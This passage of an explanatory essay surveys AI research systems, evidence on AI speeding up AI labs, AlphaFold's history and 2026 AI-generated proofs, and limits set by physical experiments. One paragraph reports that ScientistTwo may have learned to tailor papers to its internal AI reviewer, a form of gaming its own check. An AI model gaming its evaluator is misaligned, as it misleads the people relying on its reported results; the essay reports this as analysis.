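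Robin covers more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist because it also interprets laboratory results and uses them to revise its hypotheses. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that neither system can carry out a physical experiment by itself, and that both may confidently state falsehoods. In the 2000s, King's robot scientist Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment, though only within a narrow domain that people had set up.

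Experts judged 85.5 percent of the AI system Kosmos's statements about data analysis accurate, but only 57.9 percent of those that combined findings into an interpretation. The statements came from selected reports, so the rates may not hold for all of its work. If a conclusion depended on three of these interpretations and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about one time in five. Kosmos is much better at analyzing data than at interpreting the results, and a scientist still has to do the interpretation.

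King proposes a scale of scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system links several research tasks but needs people to select among its ideas or pass information along. Co-Scientist and Robin roughly fit this level. At level 3, a system runs the whole research loop, but people set the question and the range of experiments. A level 5 system would find important problems and invent new concepts and methods by itself. The scale measures how little help a system needs, not how good its work is, so a level 3 system could make a more important discovery than a level 5 system.

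### With and without a score to aim at

The newer systems do best when someone has already defined success as a number. Google's ScientistTwo received problems from 107 machine-learning papers, with their data and a scoring program. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it improved on the published method in 86 cases. In the cases where its developers analyzed the cost, a problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800. Nine human reviewers read 33 of the resulting papers and rated them about as highly as accepted papers written by humans.

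ScientistTwo also had two AI reviewers. One worked inside the system, helped revise the papers, and accepted 92 percent of them. The other took no part in development and accepted 72 percent. Some of the gap may only mean that the second reviewer is stricter, but the gap is also what we would expect if the system had learned to tailor papers to its internal reviewer. Branwen's game-playing programs had the same weakness when they could score points while their team lost.

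In November 2026, a Princeton group ran a much larger comparison of this kind (Lu, Konan and Liu, *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*). AI agents turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into research tasks without human involvement. The agents reproduced each paper's main result and set the rules for a fair comparison, such as how much data a new method could use. Other AI systems then tried to beat the paper's method, with half of each evaluation hidden from them. The leading systems succeeded 74 percent of the time.

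The result is impressive, but the comparison favored the AI systems. The human authors had to find a problem and decide what to measure, whereas the AI systems started with a problem, a metric, and a score to beat. Lu and colleagues chose papers that mainly improve some measurable quantity and need little computing power, leaving out theory and new datasets. They also shrank many of the experiments, which may have disadvantaged methods designed for a larger scale.

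AI systems have done worse without a program to score their results. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a six-day test in which an agent got the same starting point as two human teams working on open problems. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made real progress and experts rejected both. ScientistTwo uses the same model for its coding and experiments, so the model alone cannot explain the difference in results. The two systems also differ in design and tasks, but having data and a scoring program probably helped ScientistTwo a great deal.

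Evidence of such failures goes out of date quickly. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Opus 4.8 scored 10 percent, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65 percent. Gusev and Bernal Neira used the two newer models for most of their experiment, which had no score and no fixed problem. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research field, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas.

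Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimization theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programs of catalysis experiments, which nobody has run. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error so far. They have checked only part of the output and expect a full review to take months, so it is not yet known what fraction of the work is correct or new.

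King considers The AI Scientist's findings mostly incremental, and argues that real insight requires new concepts and attention to anomalies that the existing literature cannot explain. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply in effect that most scientific progress is incremental, so a machine that does only this kind of work can still replace much of what researchers do. These views are compatible, and they suggest that a controller could automate much ordinary research well before it could automate the unusual discoveries that change a field.

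The low price also weakens the argument for a single controller. Two academics with one computer ran this experiment, and many others could do the same. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that no single company or institution can control how fast the practice spreads. Their conclusion holds only while the leading AI companies keep selling access to models about as good as the ones they use themselves.

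### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research should be the easiest field to automate, because its experiments run on computers and the people who build the tools also use them. Automating it matters for centralization because a company whose AI improves its own successors might get further ahead of its rivals. The leading laboratories have published several kinds of evidence on how much of the research AI can do, and these seem at first to conflict.

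In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

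A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models, though it often suggests an AI that improves itself without help.

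The 88 percent figure measures how independently the AI works, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer who used to spend ten hours on a change now spends one hour directing an AI. A human still steers each change, but the engineer can make ten times as many. Conversely, AI could write all of the code without speeding up progress much if the laboratory spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

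The capability index is a better measure of speed and the strongest evidence against a large effect at Google DeepMind up to October. But it can't show what would have happened without AI. If research gets harder every year, a steady rate might already depend on AI's help. Kavukcuoglu sees more of the laboratory than outsiders do, but he gave no figure and has reason to present the laboratory's tools favorably. His statement is compatible with the October report if AI's contribution was large but not large enough to change the trend, or if it grew in the weeks between the report and his statement.

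OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki argued that AI developers could use perplexity to set shared safety standards.

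METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed results from 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

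The data show that something changed in OpenAI's pretraining, but not what caused it. gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that human work could explain the bend. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, a backlog of human ideas may have come into use at the same time as computing power that the company had not yet been able to use. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the explanation fits the timing well, and anyone who credits AI with the change needs to rule it out.

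Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a finished system useful. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's perplexity. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning.

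In the most direct attempt to measure AI's contribution, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of that speedup to AI.

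Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. However, other reasonable analyses of the data put the total acceleration anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check that evidence themselves.

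In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by questioning whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and AI agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and it may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

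The explanations imply different trends in 2027. A technique that arrives late should bend the trend once, after which it should stay straight. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the trend should keep getting steeper, at least until some other input runs short. This may be difficult to check, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, a moderate speed-up from AI at Anthropic seems more likely than not. The evidence for a speed-up at OpenAI is weaker, and Google DeepMind's own figures up to October are evidence against one there.

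### What people still do

People still choose most of the problems. King observes that current systems usually work in domains that people choose, with instruments, goals and permitted actions largely fixed in advance. They rarely invent a new kind of experiment or decide on their own that a question is important. Even the agents in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, which chose their own problems, needed someone to name the field. Choosing well depends on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

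People have become less necessary in the middle of the research process. Gusev and Bernal Neira first built tools that let them direct the research and check each result before it continued. They found that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait, and that the agents did more in a day without them than the supervised tools had ever done. This applies to theoretical work, but in biology people still do much of the laboratory work, and the agents have to wait for the results.

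The remaining work has shifted toward checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, 46 percent of those who save time with AI said they spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output. Proof checkers can do part of this work in mathematics, but most fields have no tool as reliable.

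Human review doesn't guarantee quality. In controlled trials, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. AI reviewers could read far more papers, but they tend to miss the same errors as one another. One study found that nine AI judges from seven model families shared so many errors that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

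Gusev and Bernal Neira partly avoided this problem by having one company's agents check the work of another's. They could do so because Anthropic and OpenAI compete and both sell access to their models. A controller without rivals would have to pay to develop different models itself.

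## What do AlphaFold and the AI proofs of 2026 show about directed breakthroughs?

The easiest test for a single controller is a directed breakthrough, meaning a discovery named in advance. AI has its best record on goals of this kind. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, set out to predict the shapes of proteins and had largely succeeded by the end of 2020. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades.

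In both cases, one company quickly did what a whole field had not managed, which should encourage anyone who favors centralized innovation. But both companies built on many other people's work.

### The folding problem and its contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Genes encode the order of the amino acids, so the sequence is easy to find, but the shape is hard to measure. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that measuring a single structure could take months or years, and that laboratories had measured the shapes of about 100,000 unique proteins out of billions with known sequences. The problem was to calculate the shape from the sequence.

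Every two years since 1994, researchers have compared their methods for predicting protein shapes in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organizers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured, or will soon measure, but has not made public. Teams submit their predictions without seeing the measurements, so they can't adjust their methods to fit them. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

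The main score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an atom is one to a few ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four percentages. John Moult, who helped found the contest, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

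On the hardest proteins, those with no relative of known shape to copy, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, and its median score across all the proteins in the contest was 92.4. It beat about 100 other teams, according to the AI news site Synced (2021). Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

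### How AlphaFold 2 turns sequences into a shape

AlphaFold 2 infers a protein's structure mostly from evolutionary evidence. It searches genetic databases for related sequences in other species and lines them up. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, because a mutation in one often requires a compensating mutation in the other. If positions 12 and 80 change together across thousands of species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, even though they are far apart on the chain.

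The network stores this information in two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which holds the evidence so far about how the two sit relative to each other. Over 48 rounds, the network uses each table to update the other. It also checks the second table for consistency across triples of positions, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C can't be far apart.

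Another part of the network then builds the shape, treating each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn freely. It starts with all the pieces at the same point and shifts them into place over eight rounds. The whole result goes back into the network three times for correction. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists can see which parts to trust.

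The first AlphaFold had done this in two separate stages. A network predicted distances between amino acids, and an ordinary optimization procedure then bent the chain to fit them. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) recounts that the team next tried to predict structures without any evolutionary information, to learn how to build physics into the network. The final system went back to using evolutionary information. It does badly with fewer than about 30 related sequences, so it had not learned to work out a shape from physics alone.

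### What DeepMind inherited

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the public Protein Data Bank, which grew from seven structures in 1971 to about 170,000 by 2020. During the 1990s, leading journals began requiring researchers to deposit the structures they published. Hill and Stein used a figure of $120,000 per structure for repeated work. At that rate, measuring 100,000 unique proteins would cost about $12 billion. Public money paid for most of the measurement, and the costly races among structural biologists helped fill the archive.

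No one built the archive to train a neural network, which would have been impossible for most of the archive's history. A farsighted controller in 1971 might still have paid for it, but would have needed some other reason, as the biologists did.

The archive may have been larger than necessary. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, on a random sample of 10,000 protein chains and got almost the same accuracy as with the full set. So a controller might have needed only a far smaller measuring program, though this would have been harder to know in 2010, and the program would still have had to cover a wide range of proteins. AlphaFold also needed the genetic databases, which other laboratories had filled for other purposes.

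DeepMind inherited many of the ideas too. Since the 1990s, biologists had been looking for pairs of positions in a protein that change together, and around 2011 several groups found statistical methods that made these pairs much easier to identify. In 2017 the computer scientist Jinbo Xu showed that deep neural networks could identify them even better. Everyone could see from the CASP results which of these ideas worked.

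DeepMind added a large team working full time on one problem, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to take a long detour into physics. At least 18 contributors to the 2021 paper share equal credit. That would be awkward in a university laboratory, where a student's career depends on being first author of a paper. Concentrated effort gave DeepMind an advantage that about 100 competing teams had failed to match.

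We can only guess how long the field would have needed without DeepMind. David Baker's laboratory in Seattle heard DeepMind's team outline its method at the end of 2020. By the following summer, before DeepMind published its code, the lab had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. One academic group could therefore nearly catch up in about seven months once it knew that the problem was soluble and roughly how, though discovering that first is much harder.

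### What other scientists did with it

DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in July 2021. That same month, *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to an organism's full set of proteins. The team included four people from outside the company. Within about a year, a free database offered more than 200 million predicted structures.

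The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by more than 40 percent, so prediction does not appear to have replaced measurement. One plausible reason is that a rough prediction helps researchers interpret X-ray data. Productive laboratories also tend to adopt new tools early, so some of the increase probably reflects who used AlphaFold 2 rather than the tool's effect.

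Protein structures still need to be measured. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with crystal structures and found a typical difference of 1.0 ångström. Two structures of the same protein, taken from crystals with different arrangements, typically differed by only 0.6 ångström. The paper recommends treating even high-confidence predictions as hypotheses.

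Follow-on innovation, which builds on an earlier discovery, has often come from people whose questions DeepMind had never considered. In 2024 biologists in Vienna and elsewhere used AlphaFold to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. The search pointed to a protein called Tmem81, and experiments in fish and mice supported the prediction. A controller could also have run that search if it had employed someone interested in fish fertilization.

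### Could one owner keep AlphaFold 3 to itself?

AlphaFold 2 is little evidence of what happens when an owner wants to restrict a discovery, because DeepMind gave it away. DeepMind had a reason to share AlphaFold 3 less freely, because its parent company, Alphabet, had set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with the technology. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront and could be worth nearly $3 billion.

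AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* on May 8, 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the group that includes most drugs. Isomorphic had the full system, but outside scientists got a website instead of the code. The website limited them to a certain number of predictions a day, a short list of small molecules, and non-commercial work. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published a result they could not properly check, and DeepMind promised to release the code to academics within six months.

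Other groups did not wait.

| Date | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | AlphaFold 3 paper and website | Limited non-commercial use, no code |
| August 2024 | HelixFold3, from Baidu | Code for non-commercial use |
| September 9, 2024 | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | Website open to drug companies |
| November 11, 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code | Non-commercial use; trained weights for academics on request |
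| November 17, 2024 | Boltz-1, from MIT researchers | Anyone, including companies |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3 preview, from an academic and industry consortium | Anyone, including companies |

On a standard test of fitting small molecules into proteins, Chai-1 succeeded in 77 percent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76 percent. Isomorphic had exclusive commercial use of a model this accurate for about four months.

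DeepMind's lead was short partly because it had described the method in detail in *Nature*, the training data were mostly public, and several organizations had the skill, computing power, and commercial or academic motive to rebuild the system. An owner can make a system harder to rebuild by publishing less about its method. In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a successor that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on difficult cases, and it released test results without explaining how the system works.

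A controller that had absorbed its rivals would have had no outside competitors to rebuild AlphaFold 3. The episode is good evidence that a company with capable competitors can't keep a published discovery to itself for long, but it is almost no evidence about a company without them.

### Three theorems from OpenAI

Mathematics requires no laboratory experiments or archive of measurements, so it is a purer test of what one organization can do with computing power. Before the results of October and November 2026, OpenAI had used this power on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* puts the effort at 10,000 AI agents. Over 88 hours, that equals about 100 years of running time for one agent.

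The next big results concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists constantly use approximations and computer simulations of the theory, and these work very well. But nobody had shown that the exact theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that some mathematical object satisfies a precise set of axioms. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains that few people had tried because the problem looked too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on.

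OpenAI's models constructed the pure theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official statement of the problem, also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that every particle in the theory has a mass of at least some fixed positive amount. That half is still open. Mathematical physicists, including Jaffe, had spent decades finding suitable axioms and constructing simpler theories that satisfy them, mostly in fewer dimensions.

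Waves can focus very sharply, but Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that they can't stay that way for long, so a wave averaged over time looks smoother than it does at its worst moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case of this local smoothing conjecture in 2019. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI announced this proof and the Yang–Mills result together on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

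One consequence is the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space, even if its volume is zero. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The third result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

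Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, 7 with Strassen's, about 5.2 with an exponent of 2.37, and about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4. Many researchers had expected the true factor to be 4 or very close to it. The exponent doesn't include fixed overhead, which can be enormous, so the theorem may not speed up any real program.

A controller that followed expert opinion might have spent years looking for a method that cannot exist. On October 26 OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard certain logic problems are. Hundreds of papers had assumed that the hypothesis was true. An AI system can try to prove a statement and its opposite at the same time for perhaps twice the cost. People find that harder because few would risk a career on the unpopular side. So in mathematics, one controller with cheap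 AI labor might try a wider range of approaches than a human field does, if it chose to.

### How people checked the proofs

All three proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI had the local smoothing proof on October 18 and the Lean version a day later. Until recently, translating a major proof into Lean could take years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

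Many of OpenAI's other results have been checked less. The company released 722 papers in October, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the computer-checked mathematics blog Xena. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Readers also have to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

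Outsiders have done much of this work for the matrix result. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the faster method within weeks in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Go Check Yourself, a small independent site, rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

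Yang–Mills was harder to check, because people could disagree about what would count as constructing the theory. OpenAI approached David Gross, a Nobel laureate who made a central discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he formed a committee with four colleagues. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

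The formal statement that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Even with a proof checker, people had to decide whether the proof addressed the right question. A controller that wrote the question, produced the answer and employed the judges could easily have missed this weakness, or had little reason to point it out.

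The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. The theorem is still true, but credit is much of what academic mathematicians work for, and a company that uses their methods without acknowledgment gives them less reason to publish new ones.

Lausson (2026) reports in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that the committee at first kept the 1,147-page proof private while it checked it, even though mathematicians had called for immediate publication. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay, but concede that the group applying such a policy should not be the one to set it. On November 25 they released everything they still held and said they would not delay releases again until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

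### Was OpenAI acting alone?

OpenAI had competitors on several of these problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on Navier–Stokes. 4 gravitons recounts that Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were using AI on Yang–Mills when OpenAI announced its result. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that in November the Lean community confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

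A single controller would have avoided some duplicated work here. But the duplication cost little by the standards of structural biology, and the race may be why OpenAI pursued these problems when it did. Mathematicians also did not depend on one supplier, because a second company could produce similar results.

DeepMind published how AlphaFold 3 worked but restricted who could use it. OpenAI handled ownership in nearly the opposite way. It has published the theorems, which anyone may now use, but has said little about how its models found the Yang–Mills proof, and the model that solved Navier–Stokes was not available to the public when the company announced the solution. Publishing the theorems therefore didn't give other people a way to make the next discoveries. Economic power probably depends more on controlling the system that makes discoveries than on owning any one of them.

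OpenAI itself describes the manuscripts containing these theorems as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said that the Navier–Stokes solution had not taught them much. AlphaFold's predictions were useful to biologists who didn't understand how the network made them, but the value of a proof often lies in the methods others can take from it.

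### Which problems can a controller attack this way?

In his lecture for the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which he shared with Jumper and Baker, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI. It should involve a huge number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimize, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

Protein structure prediction fits well because a chain can fold in an astronomical number of ways, the distance between the predicted and measured structures gives an objective, and the Protein Data Bank supplied the data. Proving a named conjecture fits too, because Lean can immediately check whether a step is valid, which makes it somewhat like a perfect simulator.

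Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, work out the economics of such a search. An innovator has *N* ingredients, each of which can be in or out, giving 2^*N* possible designs. With 30 ingredients, that is already more than a billion. A predictive model gives each design a probability of success, *q*. The innovator tests designs in order, starting with the most promising, and stops at the first success or when

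*q* < *c*

where *c* is the cost of a test as a fraction of what a success is worth. If a successful drug were worth $500 million and a test cost $5 million, *c* would be 0.01, and testing would stop once the next candidate had less than a 1 percent chance. A better model moves the successes up the list, so the innovator finds them sooner and gives up less often. But if testing is slow or expensive, much of the gain disappears.

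The model starts with one innovator and no competition, so it applies equally to a single controller and a small firm. It is most useful for showing what must be in place before the search starts. Somebody must already know the full set of designs, and Agrawal and colleagues say that current uses of AI in discovery mostly search such fixed sets. In their basic version, every success also has the same known value. Hayek argued that in a market, nobody knows that value until buyers have had the chance to refuse the product.

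| Problem | Is the objective clear? | Is there data or a simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | Yes, distance from the measured shape | Yes, a large public archive |
| Proving a named conjecture | Yes, once people agree on the formal statement | Yes, a proof checker |
| Making a computer chip use less power | Mostly, with trade-offs against speed and cost | Yes, good simulators |
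| Finding a drug that helps patients | Partly, since trials measure some benefits and harms | Only in part, because no simulator predicts patients well |
| Inventing a product like the Walkman | No, people may not know they want it | Very little before anyone sells it |

Nobody has measured what share of economic innovation meets Hassabis's criteria. About two thirds of American spending on research and development goes to development, which turns existing knowledge into new or improved products and processes. Some of that work meets the criteria, such as reducing the fuel an engine burns. Much of the rest involves deciding which improvements customers will pay for, or what to use a new machine for.

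Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*, an article from an investment firm, observes that biology and medicine lack clean ways to verify results, even though they face the greatest pressure to adopt AI. AlphaFold is consistent with this because it answered a well-defined question within biology, and finding a drug that works still requires chemistry and clinical trials.

The share of suitable problems can grow. Protein folding did not meet the criteria in 1970, when it had no archive or contest, but it did by 2018 because people had spent decades creating both. A controller could do this deliberately by choosing a field, paying for standardized measurements, and holding back some of the answers for blind tests. Its AI systems could then work on the problem.

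A controller would have one advantage over separate firms. Drug companies keep many protein structures secret, and an owner of all the companies could combine them. But separate firms can evidently get some of that benefit without common ownership. In 2025 several drug companies began training a version of OpenFold3 together on their secret structures, using software that doesn't reveal one company's data to the others.

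The same approach is harder to apply to products that don't exist yet. A controller could build an archive of everything people have bought, but in 1978 it would have had no entry for the Walkman, which went on sale in 1979. Someone would still have to decide that a field deserved a 40-year measuring program before anybody knew what the measurements would make possible.

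## How far do physical experiments limit automated discovery?

OpenAI's models could check each step of a proof almost as soon as they wrote it, but in most research somebody has to heat a powder, grow cells or wait to see whether a patient improves. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

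A short calculation shows how much this matters. If thinking takes a fraction *t* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*t*/*s* + 1 − *t*)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them for thinking and 40 for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to about 14 hours, but the experiments still take 40 days. The project is only about 2.5 times faster, and even instant thinking would barely improve on that.

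*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) works through a 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as the growth of a tumor. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the project to about 12 months. If robots also do the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. Biological waiting then takes up 83 percent of the project, up from 8 percent.

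The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, many of them for single tasks under favorable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers, whose own projects had taken six years on average, about these factors. Seven thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. One researcher said that drawing blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

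### More experiments at once, or fewer of them

The formula treats the time for experiments as fixed, but a laboratory can reduce it by running experiments in parallel. Suppose the 40 days consist of ten experiments of four days each. If none of them depends on another's result, a laboratory with ten benches can finish them all in four days, and the project becomes more than 20 times faster. The extra benches save no time if each experiment depends on the result of the one before it.

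Choosing better experiments also saves time. If AI could reach the same conclusion with five of the ten experiments, the project would take about 21 days and be almost five times faster than before. Cheap AI reasoning would help with this, because a laboratory could do much more of it before choosing the next experiment.

Robot laboratories are fast mostly because they run experiments in parallel and around the clock. In one example that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, an automated chemistry system handled 16 samples at a time and ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist spending half a day on each would have needed 344 days. The system was about 40 times faster overall, though an individual reaction may have taken just as long as it would by hand.

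Economists predicting AI's effect on growth have to decide how much automated research can speed up progress. Many use a model named after the economist Chad Jones, in which a shortage of research effort limits technological progress. The rate of progress may rise more slowly than effort. If it rises with the square root of effort, for example, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times faster. But the model sets no maximum rate, so enough researchers could produce any rate of progress immediately.

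Stanford economist Phil Trammell told the research institute Epoch AI that this can't be right. A factory that brings in more engineers to speed up an assembly line will improve it faster, but there is a limit to what any number of engineers can achieve in five minutes.

Large human teams work inefficiently partly because each member knows little about what the others are doing. AI could ease that limit by replacing many small minds with a few large ones that understand the whole project, so Trammell doesn't conclude that the model is always too optimistic. Larger minds would help with the thinking, but they would still have to wait for the assembly line to run before they could see whether a change worked.

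In some other growth models, research depends only on spending on equipment. Taken literally, these models imply that automating the researchers would change nothing. Trammell considers this too extreme and thinks the Jones model is closer to the truth. Much of mathematics fits the Jones model fairly well, while a field that shares a few expensive instruments is closer to the equipment-only models.

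### What robot laboratories have done

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The idea goes back to Adam, King's robot for studying yeast. King explains that Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them and updated the probability of each hypothesis from the results. His second robot, Eve, applied the same approach to early-stage drug discovery.

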